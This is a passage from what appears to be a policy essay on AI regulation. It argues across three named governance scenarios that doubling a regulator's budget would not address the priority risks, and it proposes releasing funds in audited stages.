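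Doubling the existing regulator's budget is a much worse choice, though it is the obvious recommendation for anyone who thinks of governance as weak or strong. In Licensed Incumbents, the authority would read files faster but still be unable to test the small model. In Civilian Freeze, a shorter queue would help patients, but the military model would remain outside the regulator's reach. In Approved Answers, the ministry would hire more people to check chatbots' answers about ministers. A parliament that wanted to spend the money anyway could release it in stages, as independent auditors confirmed that a growing share of staff hours was going to the priority risks.
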